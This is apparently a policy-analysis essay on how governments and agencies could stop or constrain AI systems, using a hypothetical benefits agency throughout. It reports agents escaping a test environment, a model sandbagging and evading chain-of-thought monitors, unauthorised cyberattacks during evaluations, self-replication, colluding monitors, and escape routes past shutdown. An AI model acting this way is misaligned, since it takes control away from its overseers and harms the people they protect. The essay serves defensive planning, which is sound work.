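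An agent's reading of a confidential file cannot be undone. To prevent that harm, a human would have had to detect the access, decide what to do and act in the time the agent took to open the files, which no human could have done. Only a control that blocked the agent's access in the first place would have helped.

A quick warning could still have limited any later harm. An agency that knows about an intrusion can close the route the agent used, look for other files it opened and tell the people affected. Each step has its own deadline, and the government couldn't take any of them using OpenAI's information until September. Better monitoring and a duty to notify the government within days would have helped, but a faster off switch would not have shortened those 84 days.

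### Copies, open weights and borders

Anthropic could withdraw its models because it controlled customers' access to them. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because users download the weights and run their own copies. The developer can delete the download page and revoke the licence, but existing copies keep working. Users can also retrain a copy, which changes the file slightly, so an investigator who searches for exact matches with the original will miss it.

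Deleting nearly all the copies of a dangerous model may not be enough. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded it and officials delete 99% of the copies. If each of the 100 remaining holders gives a copy to one new person every day, and each recipient does the same, there will be 10,000 copies again within a week. But a copy does nothing until somebody runs it, and running it takes chips. Controlling computing power can therefore still limit how much the copies do, at least if the model needs more chips than an ordinary user has.

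A system could also move without anyone releasing its weights. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre describes a system that contacts a cloud provider and arranges to run on its machines. "They can't unplug you," he says of the developer. The cloud provider could still shut the system down but may not know that it needs to, so the difficulty in this scenario is finding out who is hosting the system.

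Two sceptics quoted in the same article think such talk makes AI agents sound wilful when the people responsible were careless. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment did what they had been trained to do, and that the environment's security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the episode negligence. If they are right, better security could keep most systems from getting out, which would be easier than tracking down copies afterward. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that governments work to strengthen the protection of model weights. But negligence is common, and a copy that escapes because of it is just as hard to find as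 any other.

Even a system that stays with its owner may run in several countries. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that AI systems rely on data centres around the world, with backup equipment that preserves their work during an outage. That equipment is meant for accidents, but it also protects a system from a deliberate power cut.

Suppose the benefits supplier runs its system at home and keeps a standby in another country. The minister has the domestic data centre cut the power, and a minute later the standby takes over. Her order doesn't bind the foreign operator, and a request through its government could take weeks. But every payment has to pass through the agency's own bank, so the bank can refuse them all wherever the system runs. It is often easier to block a system's harmful actions than to shut down the computers it runs on. Blocking works less well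 for an agent that acts through thousands of websites in forty countries.

Finding the right machines also takes time. Perez gives the example of botnets, networks of hijacked computers. Even if a judge quickly issues an order against one, investigators must first identify the infrastructure through which they can disrupt it, and the harm may continue while they look.

### An attack with no known author

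Governments may also have to work out who is responsible. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND (2025), describes four runs of an exercise about this. Participants played senior US officials advising the president. In the first half, they faced a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. In the second half, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. Nobody knew the agents' motives.

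Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or somebody else. If AI agents are responsible, the United States might want to share its network data with China so that both can hunt for them, but sharing that data would help the attacker if China is responsible. Officials who don't know who is responsible may wait, and any rogue agents can keep spreading in the meantime.

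Many participants thought that by the second half it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively, because the agents had spread so far. They wanted the government to be able to analyse AI models quickly, probably with help from the companies that employ most of the experts. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. They thought the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities for such a plan.

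Smith and colleagues wrote the week's delay and the extent of the spread into the scenario, so the exercise can't show how long attribution would take or how far agents could spread. It is better evidence of what officials would lack. Slow attribution also isn't unique to AI agents. In seven other games in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, the adversary was China, which ran an influence campaign that escalated to physical attacks. Players again struggled to reach decisions in time.

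A victim can sometimes stop an attack without knowing its source, as Hugging Face did with July's intrusion. But this protects only the victim, and the attacker can move on to another company.

### Global last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assesses for RAND three options a government might use to stop a hostile AI system everywhere at once after it has spread around the world. He chose measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect. He assumes a catastrophic threat and leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres.

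The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. At its strongest, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a metal-sided building without windows would weaken the field tenfold, and each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

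Nobody could know how well this would work without trying it. It would look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, and they might respond in kind. It would also wreck the electricity and communications that people would need to fight whatever survived. An AI system with shielded robots or good backups might recover sooner than people did.

Shutting down the internet would hinder a system's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. A government could try to corrupt the protocols that route traffic, disrupt the system that translates website names into addresses, or disconnect cables and other equipment. Vermeer thinks none of these methods is likely to work fully, because the internet has so many alternative routes in so many countries. Copies already on local machines could also keep running offline. A shutdown would severely harm everyone else too. Gulf News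 cites a single faulty software update in 2024 that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt the hostile system or compete with it for resources. This would be more targeted, but nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated system, and the released programs might also escape control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. His analysis, which he calls preliminary, has little bearing on ordinary incidents, where officials would start with the local measures he leaves out. But those who rely on local controls can't assume that a global control would work if the local ones failed.

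### Drills and records that would help

Researchers could answer much of the question about timing with better incident records. Investigators could record when the harm began, when somebody noticed it, when a person with authority ordered a stop, when the activity ended everywhere, and when the harm became irreversible. With those five times for a few hundred incidents, researchers could work out how often stops came too late and which stage caused the delay. Regulators would also need reports of stops that worked, including those prompted by false alarms. Otherwise the records would have the same bias as the AI Incident Database.

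Drills can measure stages of a stop that real incidents rarely reveal. The benefits agency's next drill should begin with a fault that staff don't know about, rather than with a telephone call. The national auditor could submit fifty invented claims, arrange for the system to reject them wrongly, and time how long the agency takes to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the payments. The drill should take place on a holiday weekend at least once.

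To test whether a stop reaches the whole system, the auditor could plant harmless test agents in places where the real system's sub-agents might run, including the supplier's standby centre abroad. Staff would then try to stop everything, and the auditor would count the test agents still running. If staff stop 38 of 40, they learn that their list is incomplete and probably where the gaps are. Developers could run a similar test on open weights by releasing a harmless model, trying to recall it, and searching for copies six months later. They would find only some of the copies, so their count would be a minimum.

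Exercises on attribution should use realistic logs and let participants work out the source of the attack themselves. Organisers could vary whether the attacker is a government, a criminal group or an AI agent, and measure how long participants take to identify it correctly and how often they are confident in a wrong answer.

No practical number of drills would prove that stops always work. If the agency ran twenty and met its deadline every time, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. But even a few drills would show which steps take the most time. An agency that takes six weeks to notice a fault and nineteen minutes to stop the payments should spend its money on monitoring rather than a faster switch.

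## How each external control weakens as capability grows

The agency's drills test its controls against its current system, and those controls may no longer work when the supplier replaces the model with a more capable one. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the UN's scientific panel warned that stopping one incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. The panel also warned, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report, that today's safeguards may not hold once systems can understand and plan around them.

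Controls fail at different points because they depend on different things:

| What the control depends on | Example at the benefits agency | What would defeat it | Best current measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers' judgement | Caseworkers recheck a sample of claims | Work that people can't assess, or a system that can hide its reasons | Tests of whether monitors catch a model that is trying to evade them |
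| Secure software | The payment gateway | The ability to find and use unknown flaws without human help | The length of the security tasks that a model completes alone |
| Physical access | The data centre's power switch | The ability to get people to act for it, or to run on other machines | Tests of self-replication and persuasion |
| Public willingness to act | The minister's decision to suspend the system | Being too useful to give up | No direct measure |

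### Overseers' judgement

Overseers' judgement works fairly well for now. Jordan Taylor of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, thinks overseers can usually catch a current model that deliberately misbehaves. But overseers rely on features of today's models that may not last. For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor and four colleagues at the institute interviewed 25 experts and found more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

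The most informative of these features is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem step by step. Suppose the benefits system wrote there that a claimant looked like a fraudster but that rejecting him would raise its error rate. A monitor that read this could stop the payment, even though the payment itself would look like any other.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable broadly released model, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got certain kinds of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

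These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary text, and thinks Astra may be able to evade monitors mostly on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than Sol, drawing about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra could be misbehaving half as often, or part of the difference could be misbehaviour that monitors miss. The first explanation seems more likely, since presumably nobody had told Astra to hide during those tasks, but the second gets harder to rule out as models become harder to monitor.

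Astra also uses a looped Transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers of the network several times before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether models that reason entirely internally will become dominant. It also notes that some oversight could disappear unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

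If the written reasoning stops being informative, overseers can still judge the system by what it does. That is enough for many benefit claims, because a caseworker can decide the same claim herself and compare the results. It helps much less when a system designs economic policy, because the effects take years to appear. Human judgement fails as a control once people can't tell a good decision from a bad one in time to reverse it. Even with the same model, this will happen sooner for some tasks than for others.

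### Secure software

The payment gateway can work without anyone understanding the benefits system, but it must have no flaw that the system can find and use.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though UK AISI doesn't know whether they are part of a new, faster trend.

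The institute also runs simulated break-ins. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that one recent model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. The first model also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. UK AISI cautions that these results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems.

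UK AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a score may overstate what a model can do by legitimate means. It also found that agents scored higher when allowed more computing power, so a test with a low limit may understate what a well-funded user could get from the same model.

OpenAI classifies Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The released version includes added protections against harmful use.

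The evidence conflicts on whether Astra would attack anything without permission. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But in UK AISI's simulations, Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differed, so both results may be right, but an agency that read only its supplier's results could badly underestimate what its gateway has to withstand.

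During a routine UK AISI cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. SecurityBrief UK reports that the institute is now reviewing how it designs evaluations, so that containment doesn't depend on a model choosing not to test its limits. This suggests that containment had partly depended on that choice. A control can look external while relying on the system's restraint, and its operators may not find out until they test a less restrained model.

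The agency's gateway should stay secure longer than most software, because a small program with fixed rules gives an attacker few openings. But it runs on an operating system and exchanges data with the bank, and both give an attacker many more.

### Physical access

Cutting the power stops an AI system even if it has broken into every program in the data centre, unless it has a copy elsewhere or persuades a technician to restore the power.

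Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found self-replication capabilities rising fast. Replicating in a test is probably easier than finding real machines, paying for them and staying on them undetected for months. These results therefore give early warning, but they don't show that any system could escape a real shutdown.

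Models can also make up for people's lack of skill at physical work. The same report found that non-experts with AI help were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure as those with internet access alone. But those non-experts presumably wanted the help, whereas the system would have to persuade the technician. UK AISI has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, but persuading someone in conversation is different from getting a technician to break a rule when he could lose his job for it.

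Physical controls will therefore probably outlast software controls, as long as officials know which buildings the system runs in.

### Public willingness to act

People may be unwilling to stop a system because they find it too useful, even if it has no dangerous abilities. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer points out that a plan for humans to switch off a dangerous AI requires them to judge it well and then act on that judgement. They may instead be tempted to keep the AI running for its benefits.

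People who have invested heavily in AI have a further reason not to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. A government that wanted a long pause would face opposition from those expecting income from such contracts.

Willingness is also the hardest of the four to measure. Polls can measure support for an off switch, but not whether people would still support it on the day their payments stopped. The agency could instead check its own record for how many decisions changed after a challenge and whether ministers let withdrawal drills finish despite complaints. This control weakens if the agency loses its replacements for the system, even if the model never changes.

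### Why more layers may help less than expected

The agency can combine several controls and hope that one works when another fails. This helps less if the controls fail for the same reasons.

Suppose the agency has three safeguards against a bad batch of payments: staff who review unusual claims, the gateway, and the bank's fraud check. Suppose also that each misses 10% of bad batches. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of bad batches, or one in a thousand.

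Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures share one cause, such as a false entry in the register of claimants that all three consult. That cause defeats all three 2% of the time. Each also fails for its own reasons about 8% of the time, so the joint failure rate is about 0.02 + 0.08³, or roughly 2%. Twenty times as many bad batches get through as before, nearly all because of the shared cause.

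Adding more safeguards that consult the same register barely helps:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 2.64% |
| Three | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| Five | 0.001% | 2.00% |

Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor and estimate it with a structured checklist. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the idea to audits of AI agents. It cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques because techniques that all failed under the same conditions would protect people no better than one.

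*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, suggests using safeguards that measure different things and rely on different technologies, signal paths and power sources. In the agency's case, the bank could check a claimant's identity against its own records instead of the register. If this cut the fraction of failures that are shared from a fifth to a tenth, the joint failure rate would fall to about 1.1%. Making every safeguard twice as reliable, with a fifth of failures still shared, would reduce it to about 1.0%, but would probably cost much more. An independent safeguard still has to be good enough and act soon enough to matter.

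The calculation treats failures as accidents. A capable system trying to get a payment through would look for weaknesses the safeguards share. The fraction of failures they share would then grow with the system's ability, and the joint failure rate could climb from 2% towards 10%. Testing each safeguard separately might show no change, since each would still miss 10% of bad batches.

### Checks that depend on the same oversight

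Rost finds a similar problem in political institutions. An accountable institution has to make its reasoning visible, justify its decisions to somebody, and face consequences for poor performance. In a central bank, one of these can be weak while the others still work. When an institution is far more capable than its overseers, all three weaken together, because each needs overseers who can evaluate the institution for themselves.

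Rost extends this to people's power to contest a decision and to the decision's legitimacy, which on one view requires citizens to be able to follow the reasons for it. The European Commission, for example, faces checks from national experts, who must be able to evaluate a proposal, from courts, which must be able to tell whether the Commission has exceeded its powers, and from voters, who must understand what it is doing in their name. A superintelligent agent in the Commission's place could defeat all three checks at once.

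At the benefits agency, a claimant can appeal to a tribunal, the national auditor can inspect the accounts, and the legislature can refuse to renew the system's authority. If all three bodies have to ask the system whether it was right to deny a claim, they provide roughly as much protection as a single check.

Rost treats correction separately from accountability, legitimacy and contestation. Those three weaken together when people can't evaluate the system, whereas correction fails if the system can get round it. This distinction helps the case for external control, because the bank can refuse payments from a system that nobody understands. But somebody has to decide when the bank should refuse, and that decision depends on the same weakened oversight. The agency could have a working switch without being able to tell when to use it. Authority that expires by default avoids part of this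 problem because it ends without anyone having to find a fault, but whoever renews it still needs evidence.

Rost's argument comes from political theory, and no measurements back it. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see, which better research tools might reveal, from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw it. Only the second kind would make the joint weakening of the controls permanent, and a system that decides benefit claims is unlikely to need such reasoning.

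### AI overseers

Caseworkers recheck 2% of the benefits system's decisions. A second AI system could read all of them, and developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI. But this is only partly external control, because even though the agency wouldn't rely on the benefits system's disposition, it would still rely on the second system's disposition to report what it finds.

Using a model to monitor a copy of itself is particularly risky. Studies cited in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* found that this monitoring gets worse when the two copies collude. Researchers have improved it by regenerating the monitored copy's output, by using a weaker model that they trust, and by paraphrasing the output, which can remove signals hidden in the wording.

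*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) examines the use of several different models and claims only that more things then have to go wrong before a harmful action passes unnoticed. The models can still share a hidden weakness, read the same misleading information or depend on one compromised tool. The agency also shouldn't assume that two systems can't communicate just because nobody connected them. OpenAI had meant to isolate the 1,200 agents that METR and Redwood found sharing a message board.

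A weaker AI overseer is easier to trust but also easier to fool. Each new model widens the capability gap between trusted overseers and the models they oversee, unless researchers also learn how to tell whether stronger overseers can be trusted. AI overseers will help in the long run only if that research keeps pace with model capabilities.

The agency can make the overseer's disposition matter less by restricting what the overseer can do. Suppose the overseer can hold a payment for a person to check but can never approve one that the gateway refuses. It could still do harm by holding payments needlessly, which claimants would soon report, or by failing to hold bad ones, which is harder to notice. The auditor could test for such failures by submitting claims with known faults, although a capable overseer might recognise the test.

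### Hardening the targets

People can also protect the things an AI system might attack, such as banks, power stations, hospitals and laboratories. These defenses are truly external because they do not depend on what the attacker wants. They also protect against criminals using open-weight models and against copies of an AI system that people cannot shut down.

But hardening doesn't revoke any authority. The benefits system is already authorized to request payments from the bank, and a better-defended bank would still pay a well-disguised bad claim. Hardening helps revocation when it protects the means of revoking, such as the gateway, the offline records and the power switch.

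Most of the available methods are old: disconnecting important machines from networks, limiting how much data can leave them, encrypting records, and requiring several people to approve an action. Human attackers have already beaten defences like these. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems had no internet connection. Requiring three officials to approve an action doesn't help if the same false story convinces all three.

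Defenders may also have little time. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. So once a closed model with a dangerous skill is released, the bank may have about half a year before anyone can download a model with the same skill, but large organisations often take years to replace old software. The bank can also use the new models for defence. UK AISI has had frontier models search its own research platform for faulty security settings.

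Hardening is more convincing for a short list of essential systems than for a whole country, because an attacker needs only one target that the defenders overlooked.

### The safety valve

Conitzer's proposal, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), is to give an AI the primary goal of being shut down and, if it can't achieve that, the secondary goal of doing useful work. A weak system works because it can't reach its off switch, but one that becomes more capable than its developers expected can reach the switch and turns itself off.

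The design places the AI inside two nested barriers. The developers make the outer barrier as strong as they can. They make the inner barrier just weak enough that any worrying ability would get the AI through it, and put a simple off switch on the other side. For example, they could set up a public web page that opens the inner barrier when visited. If the AI gains unrestricted access to the internet, the quickest way to achieve its main goal is to visit that page and switch itself off.

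Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this design would never create a dangerously capable AI. It rests on four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, there is a lesser set that is enough to get through the inner barrier.
2. Developers will test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI will immediately get through the inner barrier and press the switch.
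4. The developers will then stop building stronger systems.

If all four hold, an AI that is not yet dangerous shuts itself down first, and nobody builds the dangerous one. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and presents the proof mainly to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof. The first requires developers to anticipate every dangerous ability, and the second rules out a sudden jump in capability. The fourth again depends on public willingness, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off may strengthen the inner barrier and continue.

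The third assumption makes the safety valve mostly a form of motivation selection. The barriers are external, but the shutdown happens only because the AI wants it, so an AI that didn't want it could stay away from the web page. Conitzer accepts that the design combines control of capability with control of motives. The AI might also do damage to get itself shut down, or create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Soares and colleagues found the first danger in large rewards for shutdown. Conitzer proposes providing a quick and harmless way to shut down, which helps only if the AI prefers it.

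An external version would leave out the wish. The agency could place false credentials, which no legitimate task needs, among the system's files and have the gateway block all payments if anyone used them. This tripwire works whatever the system wants, as long as the system doesn't recognise it. Conitzer's version has the advantage that the AI has no reason to avoid the trigger, even if it knows where the trigger is. Conitzer suggests using it alongside other safety methods.

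The valve could also shut down a system that people depend on. Suppose the benefits system works for eight years, then uses a newly published scientific discovery to switch itself off. An older version might do the same once it learned of the discovery. If the agency had no other way to pay people, the valve would cause an emergency by working as intended.

### Signs that authority should be narrowed

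Controls usually weaken before they fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) draws on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's finding that organisations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong. Their staff also keep an outdated picture of a system after it has changed. Audits and records of changes can reveal these problems before an accident, and having neither is itself a warning sign.

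The auditor can look for what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls fictional human oversight, in which reviewers exist but lack the time, evidence, authority or incentive to disagree. If caseworkers used to overturn 3% of the claims they reviewed and now overturn 0.1%, the system may have improved, or they may have stopped checking. The auditor can find out which by planting faulty claims in the sample.

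Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. The agency could compare how often the supplier changes the model with how long the auditor needs to test it. If testing takes three weeks and the supplier releases a new version every two, the agency will always be running a version that nobody has finished checking.

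Officials should decide in advance what each sign will trigger, as stock exchanges do when they fix the price fall at which trading halts. The agency might adopt rules like these, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

| Sign | Threshold | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss planted faults | More than 10% in a month | Sends all new claims to caseworkers |
| New versions arrive faster than the auditor can test them | Twice in a row | Keeps the last tested version |
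| The supplier reports that a new model is harder to monitor | Any significant drop | Halves the daily payment limit until the auditor has another way to check |
| The gateway blocks attempts to use forbidden accounts | Any rise that staff can't explain within a week | Cancels all but the essential credentials |
| Staff take longer to restore payments in withdrawal drills | A quarter longer than last year | Moves a tenth of claims to another system |

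Narrowing an AI's authority, like suspending one of five suppliers, does little harm if it turns out to be a mistake. Officials can therefore act early, while the controls still work.

A strategic system could try to keep every figure just inside its threshold, so the agency should keep some tests secret and change them often. Taylor and colleagues also want developers to keep their most informative and fragile monitoring sources out of training, since a model trained against a monitor may learn to satisfy it without behaving better. They want developers to forecast whether the properties they rely on will last, so that someone notices when a safety argument stops holding. The agency can build a similar safeguard into its own rules by treating a missing measurement as a failed one. For example, if nobody has planted a faulty claim since the spring, new claims go to the caseworkers until somebody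 does.
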